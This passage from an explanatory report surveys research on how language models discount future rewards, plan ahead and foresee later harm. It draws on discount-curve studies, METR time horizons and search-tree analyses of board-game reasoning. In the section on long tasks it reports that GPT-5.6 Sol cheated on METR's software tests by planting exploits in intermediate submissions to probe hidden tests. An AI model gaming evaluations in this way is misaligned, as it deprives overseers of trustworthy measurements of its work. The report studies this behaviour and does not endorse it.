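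Kanwal and colleagues then interpret ethical theories as ways of allocating a limited budget. They describe utilitarianism as considering many beings to a moderate depth, and contractualism, which asks whether everyone affected could reasonably accept an action, as considering few beings in great depth. They describe virtue ethics as relying on habits learned earlier, with no look-ahead when acting. They call these descriptions caricatures, and many defenders of the theories would reject them. For example, people who think it is wrong to break a promise don't usually base that view on how long it would take to work out the consequences.

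The trade-off is convincing, but Kanwal and colleagues measure mistakes against an ideal evaluation that has its own limits. They assume the machine already knows everyone's welfare and how actions affect it. The ideal also discounts later welfare, so someone must decide whose welfare counts, and how much, before the model can show how to use a budget well.

### Stakes, reversibility and harms nobody has thought of

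A machine has good reason to think harder about decisions that are important and hard to reverse, because further computation is worth more there. Suppose a deeper look costs 0.5 units and has a 10% chance of revealing that the machine's preferred action is a mistake. If the district could correct the mistake next year for a total loss of 2 units, looking would be worth 0.2 units, which is less than it costs, so the machine should act. If the mistake would cause the district a permanent loss of 200 units, looking would be worth 20 units, so the machine should look first.

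When an action is reversible, the machine can also learn by trying it, which may take fewer resources and be more accurate than running another simulation. If the action is irreversible, the machine would discover a mistake too late to undo it. But delay can also do permanent harm, as it does to a patient who can't breathe, so thinking for longer isn't always more cautious.

The result also depends on who pays for the computing. If the machine's owner pays the 0.5 units and the residents would suffer the 20-unit expected loss, an owner who counted only their own costs would set the machine to stop immediately. The calculation has to include the residents' losses and measure them on the same scale as the computing cost.

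A more serious difficulty is that the machine can only estimate the value of finding something its model already treats as possible. Horvitz observed that there was no formal theory of how to formulate a problem, and that engineers often relied on experts to list everything relevant. Suppose the aquifer machine's model omits the possibility that empty rock can collapse. The machine might run a million simulations of rainfall and pumping, but none would include a collapse. Even its estimate of the value of perfect information would cover only the uncertainties in the model, so it could correctly calculate that more simulation was worthless and still make a permanent mistake.

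A designer can allow for harms missing from the simulations with a rough estimate. A 1% chance that free pumping causes an unforeseen loss of 2,000 units would lower its score by 20. Running the same simulations again wouldn't reduce that chance, so the estimate would be a reason to choose safer actions, not to compute more. The machine might do better to search the records of other districts or ask a hydrologist what had gone wrong there. The designer could estimate the value of such searches from how often past ones revealed a new danger.

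The designer could also require a minimum depth of evaluation, or human approval, before any irreversible action. This would help with dangers that people already recognise. But the machine would have to identify which actions were irreversible, and if its model left out the collapse of rock in an emptied aquifer, it would predict that the aquifer would eventually refill.

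## How language models trade sooner against later rewards

Ordinary planning programs have a discount factor that an engineer can look up, but language models don't. Even if a model's developers used a discount factor (γ) in training, we can't infer from it how the finished model will compare $1,000 today with $2,000 in five years. Researchers therefore use a method from behavioural economics. They give the model many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then work out what discounting would explain its answers.

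### From choices to a discount curve

Suppose a model picks $1,000 now over $1,100 in a year, but picks $1,500 in a year over $1,000 now. Its *indifference point*, the later sum it would pick half the time, lies between $1,100 and $1,500. If it is $1,250, money a year away counts for 1,000/1,250, or 80%, of its face value. Researchers find the indifference point for several delays and fit a curve to the resulting percentages.

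The curve is usually either exponential, which is the geometric discounting that machines use, or hyperbolic, which falls quickly at first and then slowly. Both curves in this table reach 50% after a year.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 67% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% |
| 24 months | 25% | 33% |
| 60 months | 3% | 17% |

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The discount weights they calculated for GPT-4o lay close to a hyperbolic curve and far from an exponential one. Across the models they compared, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as models got larger, and the exponential one fitted worse.

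Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a model's discount curve can't establish this without its steepness. A hyperbolic curve that falls to half after one month leaves a reward five years away with less than 2% of its value, while an exponential curve that loses 1% a month leaves it with 55%. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models for which the method worked.

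*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a direct test for the choice reversals that hyperbolic discounting can cause. The researcher offers the same two rewards twice, once with the smaller one available immediately and once with both far in the future. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so their curves predict reversals but don't show that any happen.

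### Impatient models and patient ones

The first studies found models more impatient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated discount rates for GPT models that were well above those documented for humans and differed between languages. GPT-3.5 responded to the size of the rewards only when both came within the same timeframe, so no later sum would have made it wait, and it had no indifference point. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and all of them discounted more steeply than people.

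Later studies found the opposite. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, and the models clustered at the patient end. For four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, the estimated discount factor was above 1, which would make $100 later worth more than $100 now, even though someone who received the money now could keep it until then.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-question test of human patience. The models' discount rates were between a third and an eighth of the human rate of about 0.013 a day. Under the hyperbolic formula, a reward 100 days away keeps between 70% and 86% of its value at the models' rates, compared with 43% at the human rate.

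Newer models may be more patient, but these studies also used different sums, delays and questions, so we can't treat their results as a trend.

### Dilemmas about the short and the long term

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), an older study, used ethical dilemmas instead of discount curves. Two language models wrote 1,730 dilemmas, each of which sets one good aim against another. One of the four types sets short-term needs against long-term ones.

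They gave 20 models four versions of every dilemma, varying the order of the options and the form of the question. They counted a preference only when a model gave the same answer to all four versions, and they excluded nine models whose answers were too rarely consistent. The other eleven preferred the long-term option 83.69% of the time on average. Even the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same answer to all four versions in only 82.7% of the dilemmas.

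Yuan and colleagues then added a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good outcome to the alternative. Across all four types of dilemma, GPT-4o changed its choice in only 5.6% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B changed in 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models lean towards deontology. The result also weakens any inference from the 83.69%, because a model that keeps its choice despite the bad outcome may be choosing the option that sounds far-sighted without comparing the options' consequences.

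### Telling a model to be patient

Developers may want a model that advises people with different goals to adjust its time preference on request. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models could do this in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. Each model saw a list of eight choices between a few cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks, and had to name the first one where it would wait. The researchers converted that answer into a discount factor. They then compared the discount factors from models told to be future-oriented with those from the same models told to be present-oriented.

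The largest possible shift was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted more after the instruction to think about the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer on every trial, while the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators.

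The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. That may explain why they followed the instructions, but two models are too few to rule out other causes.

The scores are hard to compare with those from other studies. A discount factor of 0.95 over four weeks leaves 51% of a reward's value after a year, so even the most "patient" answer on this list implies steep discounting. People also tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and the largest sum here was 20 cents.

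### When longer waits need less compensation

A discount curve makes sense only if a model wants more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked whether models do. They offered sums of up to $85 with gaps of 7 to 180 days between the sooner and the later reward. They then fitted the probability that a model waits as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

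where d is the gap in days, r is the premium (the extra money for waiting, as a share of the sooner sum), and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at a premium of

r = −(b₀ + b₁d) / b₂

For a sensible chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the required premium rises with the delay. With invented values of b₀ = −1, b₁ = −0.02 and b₂ = 5, the premium is 32% for a 30-day wait and 92% for a 180-day wait.

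For Qwen3-4B, the premium required for waiting fell as the delay grew. For most of the other models, including several from the Llama and Olmo families, the premium also did not rise consistently with the delay, even in some versions that reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Its premium rose with the delay whether or not it reasoned first, although reasoning changed the size of the premium.

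The disordered answers are hard to call a preference. Suppose a model takes $110 in six months over $100 now, but takes $100 now over $125 in one month. Together, those answers rank $110 in six months above $125 in one month, even though the $125 is more money and comes sooner. Some models may not be responding to the amounts at all. In a separate task about gambles, Tak and colleagues found that one version of Olmo mostly chose based on the order in which the options appeared.

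### Locating time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for a source of these choices inside one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without reasoning first. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces numbers called *activations*. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, to distinguish short-term from long-term choices. The probe was most accurate at layer 26, where it reached 99.2%. They also copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which ones changed the choice. These methods, together with two calculations of how much each component influenced the answer, pointed to layers 17 to 35 as the source.

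The model's activations for time spans from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, the activations instead formed two groups, one for choosing the sooner reward and one for choosing the later reward.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. If the two had been equally likely before steering, the long-term one would then have a 77% chance. When the model wrote freely, it wrote more about strategy when steered towards the long term and more about urgent priorities when steered towards the short term. Slightly stronger steering made the text worse.

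The probe's success alone would have been weak evidence. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. Another probe could decode the reliability of a chain of reasoning, an unrelated property, from much of the same region. The steering result is stronger evidence because steering changed the model's behavior, but it comes from one model, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it suggestive.

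The same model failed a simpler test. It had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model picked the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference had stayed stable when the order changed. Among the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

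### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers present the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments with different risks and returns. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently. Changing an option's position or adding a plainly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another, but this affected the choice only when a model was nearly indifferent. If the same is true of choices about time, it is a serious problem for discount curves, because they consist entirely of indifference points.

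Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, which removes a bias towards one position but can hide a failure to understand the question. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between $1,000 now and any later sum. *EconEvals* (2025) guards against this by adding two scores to its test of patience. One measures whether the model can do a closely related task with a single clear objective, and the other measures whether its choices are consistent enough to count as a tendency.

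Reasoning before answering also changes the results, but not always in the same direction. On the 27-question test, it made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Any single discount rate reported for "language models" therefore depends heavily on which models the study included and how they were set up to answer.

Questions about money add another complication because they have a financially correct answer. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,276 in five years, so a saver should wait for any larger sum. A model that applied this rule would produce an exponential curve that reflected the interest rate rather than the weight the model gives to later welfare. A model that always picked the larger sum would look perfectly patient. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise money when nobody gives them a goal.

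The models can't spend the money themselves, so they may only be imitating what people write about saving and spending. Imitation would explain why a model told to act as a finance minister becomes more patient, but a model with its own time preference could also play that role when asked. Steering doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the researchers could have changed the model's idea of what a patient person would choose rather than a preference of its own.

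### From stated choices to a model's own actions

A model that chooses to wait for $1,500 in a survey might still, in a software project, take a shortcut that causes trouble a month later. None of these studies tested whether a model's discount curve predicts its behaviour in such tasks.

The closest evidence concerns preferences other than those between sooner and later rewards. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used 15 standard economic tests to estimate how much models valued their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which private gain conflicted with the common good, including one about a shared resource. The test estimates did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one game helped predict play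 in the others, so the models' behaviour had some stable pattern that the tests missed.

A discount curve also doesn't measure foresight. The survey question states both rewards and their dates, but a model acting in the world has to predict the later consequences itself. A model that didn't discount at all could still recommend free pumping if it didn't predict that the aquifer would run dry. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate discounting separately from the chance that a model considers only the next step. Someone who saw only the recommendation to pump couldn't tell which of the two had caused it, and the remedies differ, because steering a model towards patience wouldn't help if it had never predicted the damage.

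A model's stated choices are more informative when its job involves similar choices, such as advising a household whether to take a lump sum or a pension. A model that sets lower compensation for longer waits is unfit to give that advice, whether its answers come from a preference or from imitation. A developer can also ask a model the same questions before and after further training to see whether its advice has become more short-sighted.

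## How far ahead language-model agents look

Suppose the district has a language-model agent rewrite the software that controls its pumps, a job that would take a programmer two days. The agent might have compared several designs first, or written the first one that looked reasonable and fixed errors as they appeared. It may or may not have foreseen that the new software would run the wells all night and lower the water table over the next decade.

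Completing a long task, searching ahead before acting, and foreseeing what happens after the task ends are separate abilities. An agent could be good at one and poor at the others. Answering that it would wait for a larger sum of money doesn't show that a model has any of them. Researchers have the most data on completing long tasks, but foreseeing what happens afterward matters most for evaluating consequences.

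### Completing long tasks

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent would complete in half its attempts. To measure the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time.

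*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Even for Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

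Measurement soon became even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, its estimates of the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, and it trusted none of them. In September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

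The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how far ahead an agent plans. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this with little look-ahead by trying a fix, reading the error message and trying again, as long as it can undo its mistakes.

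The measure also leaves out what happens after the task. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. An attempt would count as a success even if the agent's code passed every check but corrupted a database a month later. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole, which suggests that the automatic checks also miss some faults already present at scoring.

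Some of the cheating looks like forethought. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden set of tests. This is the kind of preparatory step that Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to discourage. But the model could have worked out the plan in advance or repeated a trick that had worked in training, and we can't tell which from a success rate.

### Search trees from a board game

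Researchers can check which future moves a reasoning model considers by reading what it writes before it answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this for four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good play.

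Chen and colleagues analysed the reasoning of 14 of the 27 models that played a tournament of 1,404 games, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS. They left out the other 13, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because only summaries of their reasoning are available. They had GPT-5 read 9,696 pieces of reasoning and list every move the player considered, with the replies it expected. A person did the same for 140 of these pieces and agreed with GPT-5 on the greatest depth of lookahead in 98.6% of cases.

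The deepest line in a model's reasoning averaged 1.78 plies, or less than one move by each player. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier researchers estimated that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with depth increasing with skill. The comparison is rough because they inferred the human depths from people's moves, and a model might evaluate some replies without writing them down.

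Models that considered more first moves won more often. Among models that considered similar numbers of first moves, those that searched deeper did no better.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the deeper moves they wrote down. They compared several formulas for predicting a model's choice. The *full-tree* formula scores the position at the end of each line and passes the scores back by minimax. The *myopic* formula scores only the position immediately after the model's own move. A third formula mixes the two:

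V = (1 − γ) · h + γ · V_later

Here h is the score of the position itself, V_later is the score passed back from the positions that follow, and γ sets how much those later positions count.

Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B looks worth 3 and falls to 2 after the best reply. The myopic formula picks A and the full-tree formula picks B. The mixture picks A when γ is below 2/7, or about 0.29, and B when it is higher.

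The myopic formula predicted the moves better for all 13 models with enough data, and the best-fitting γ was close to zero. With a more general way of scoring positions, γ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. A model with a γ of 0.44 would choose B, so at least one model may have partly used its deeper search.

These models are less short-sighted than the word "myopic" suggests, because the score of a position includes the opponent's threats, such as three in a row with a free fourth cell. A model that detects this threat can block it without simulating the opponent's next move, so the position score works like a terminal value. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

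Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again without further thinking. Deleting only the final statement of the decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows the effect of deleting more.

| Text deleted along with the final decision | Moves changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| The longest discussion of a move the model had rejected | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
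| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about later moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, and nearly all of the effect comes from its shallowest part. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper text has a negligible effect. The deletions show that a model can do without the deeper text once it has the shallow text, but they don't rule out that the deeper search shaped the shallow text. A paragraph that mentions only the chosen move could contain a verdict such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by considering later moves. The poor fit of the full-tree formula is better evidence against this possibility.

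### Greedy steps and explicit look-ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found a similar weakness in agents that act in an environment. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a *greedy* policy, in which the agent takes whichever next step looks best in isolation.

Their main tests used knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To find the river that runs through a novelist's birthplace, for example, an agent has to move from the novelist to a town and then to the river. Every graph contained a path to the answer, and each action had a fixed result, so an unpredictable environment couldn't explain the failures. The researchers also constructed traps, first steps that scored well immediately but led away from the answer.

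They compared greedy choice with three alternatives. *Beam search* keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by their immediate scores. *Look-ahead* simulates a short way along each path before choosing. The third is the researchers' own planner, FLARE, which works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a limited number of actions.
2. The planner simulates paths from the present state, by default three steps long.
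3. A language model scores whole paths by comparing them with one another.
4. The planner passes these scores back to the earlier actions on each path.
5. It takes the best first action and plans again from the new state.

FLARE is therefore a receding-horizon planner. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two agent designs on three sets of questions.

| Strategy | Fell into first-step trap | Recovered after first error | CWQ accuracy | WebQSP accuracy | GrailQA accuracy |
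|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Beam search fell into the traps more often than greedy choice did, even though it considered more paths. The strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, and they all failed when the forced first action led into a trap.

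FLARE also made up for a smaller model. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o choosing steps greedily in five of six comparisons and lost the other by 0.1 percentage points. FLARE needs more computation for each decision, but it was more accurate than beam search and simple look-ahead when total computation was similar.

The results were less one-sided in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through a series of text commands. A standard agent completed 61.3% of tasks and FLARE completed 77.8%. A tree-search agent that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, so replanning seems to have helped. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's explicit search. Training can apparently provide much of the same benefit, which weakens the claim that step-by-step reasoning is inherently short-sighted.

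Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. If its scores favour action a over action b, we can construct an environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as we like. The proof allows scores that, unlike a terminal value, contain no information about the future, so it can't show how short-sighted language models are. The experiments suggest that the scores from Llama 8B and 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contained too little information about later steps.

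### Foreseeing harm after the task

Advice can do harm long after the conversation is over, whereas in a board game or a graph search every consequence that counts arrives before the end. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 100 prompts to test whether models could recognise such harm. The prompts looked innocent but could lead to bad outcomes if someone acted on the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which covered areas such as education, work and relationships, and a human annotator checked them.

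One method simulates how advice might affect society. A language model lists events that could follow from a proposed answer, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would take days, months or years. The method selects the most likely and most serious events, identifies groups of people they would affect and generates those groups' concerns. The original model then revises its answer.

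Sun and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% on the 100 prompts. They also ran the method on existing safety tests, using GPT-4o-mini for both the answers and the simulations. It usually produced better answers than asking the model to reason step by step. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have been able to predict some consequences that didn't affect its answers until the procedure made it list them. Most of these tests involve openly harmful requests, though, so they are weaker evidence about foresight than the new prompts are.

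One example copied the Volkswagen emissions scandal without naming the company. An engineer asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily change the engine's performance. The model at first explained how to build it. After simulating an investigation and a public outcry, it advised against the plan. This is a useful change, but the scandal was probably in the model's training data, so the example isn't good evidence that the model could predict a new one.

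The result on the 100 prompts is also hard to interpret. All of them could lead to harm, so a method that only made the model more suspicious would score better too. A fairer test would include similar-looking prompts that were harmless. Sun and colleagues didn't estimate how likely one event was to lead to another, beyond the rough labels. Of the mistakes they examined in the simulated chains of events, 71.6% were errors of cause and effect, which is worrying for a method that depends on causal predictions.

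*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on a related problem. It found that the models judged requests more by wording than by likely outcome, and that reasoning versions were no better.

### Why agents might rely on shallow evaluation

Training may be one cause, because developers often reward a model for its final result, whether or not its written look-ahead influenced that result. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for using their deeper analysis. They add that training does little to discourage unused analysis, because the extra text doesn't lower the reward unless developers limit the amount of text.

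Training explains why language-model agents fail to foresee later damage better than it explains why they search only a few moves ahead in games. Damage that occurs after a training episode ends does not affect the model's score, but losing a game during the episode lowers it. A model trained on enough games should therefore learn to look for the moves that cause losses.

Shallow evaluation may also be sensible if a model predicts badly. A model that predicts each move correctly 80% of the time would get a line of four moves right only 41% of the time. Giving that line little weight would be reasonable, for the same reason that a planner with a faulty model can do better with a shorter horizon.

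The evidence on look-ahead fits this explanation. Look-ahead helped in the knowledge graphs, where the planner could find out exactly where each action led. It also helped Holt and colleagues' fact-recording agent, which kept a new fact only if it improved the agent's predictions on a replay of the attempt it had just finished.

We still don't know whether the four-in-a-row models were right to rely on their shallow analysis. Chen and colleagues tested which formula best predicted the models' moves, not which would win more games. A direct test would be to apply the full-tree formula to the models' own search trees, play the moves it recommends, and count the wins. If those moves lost more often than the models' actual moves, the models would have been right to ignore their deeper search.

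Models may also lose track of the present situation. The four-in-a-row players received each row of the board as a compressed code, such as "1WBB5" for one empty cell, a white piece, two black pieces and five empty cells. A player that misread the code would make bad predictions however carefully it searched.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The researchers trained probes to read the model's position and progress from its internal activations. In situations not used for training, the probes correctly detected whether the model had the key 100% of the time before it reasoned and 89.5% of the time afterwards. They located the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8%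 afterwards.

The probes recovered less precise information about the model's position as it reasoned, which gives some support to the state-tracking explanation. Yet the model's actions became more consistent with the beliefs and preferences the researchers had estimated. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Better tracking wouldn't have prevented those mistakes, because the model already had the information it needed.

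Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. This might help explain why deleting later analysis has so little effect in four-in-a-row, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

These measurements have limits. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's preferences from its actions, but the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some apparent conflicts between belief and action may therefore be errors in the estimated preferences. A probe can also detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses.

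### Newer models and deployed agents

The models in these studies of search and foresight date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies tested Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may well look further ahead. In the four-in-a-row tournament, GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more when it had a larger reasoning budget. But it could have won more because it considered more first moves, so longer reasoning doesn't by itself show deeper planning.

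Outside researchers often can't check how far ahead current models look, because they can see only summaries of many leading models' reasoning. OpenAI did give METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning for its evaluation. With the same access, researchers could repeat the search-tree analysis on current models.

Deployed agents also work under different conditions. Four-in-a-row has fixed rules and ends after at most 36 moves. An agent working on a company's software can run tests and reverse some mistakes, so it has less need for deep search. But it may have to deal with people who react to its changes and with faults that appear only after weeks of use. The 100 written scenarios test only whether a model can spot danger in someone else's request. An agent in the middle of a long job would have to notice, unprompted, that one of its own routine actions was dangerous.

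A more direct test would be to give an agent a task with a tempting shortcut that causes trouble only after the usual scoring. For example, the agent could fix a program in a way that slowly fills the disk and crashes the server after 30 days. Researchers would run the finished system through a simulated month and count the crashes, then repeat the task, this time telling the agent that they would check the server after a month. If the agent avoided the shortcut only after that warning, it could probably foresee the crash but didn't look for it or give it enough weight without being told. If it took the shortcut both times, the researchers could ask it what the change would do to the server, to find out whether it could predict the crash at all.
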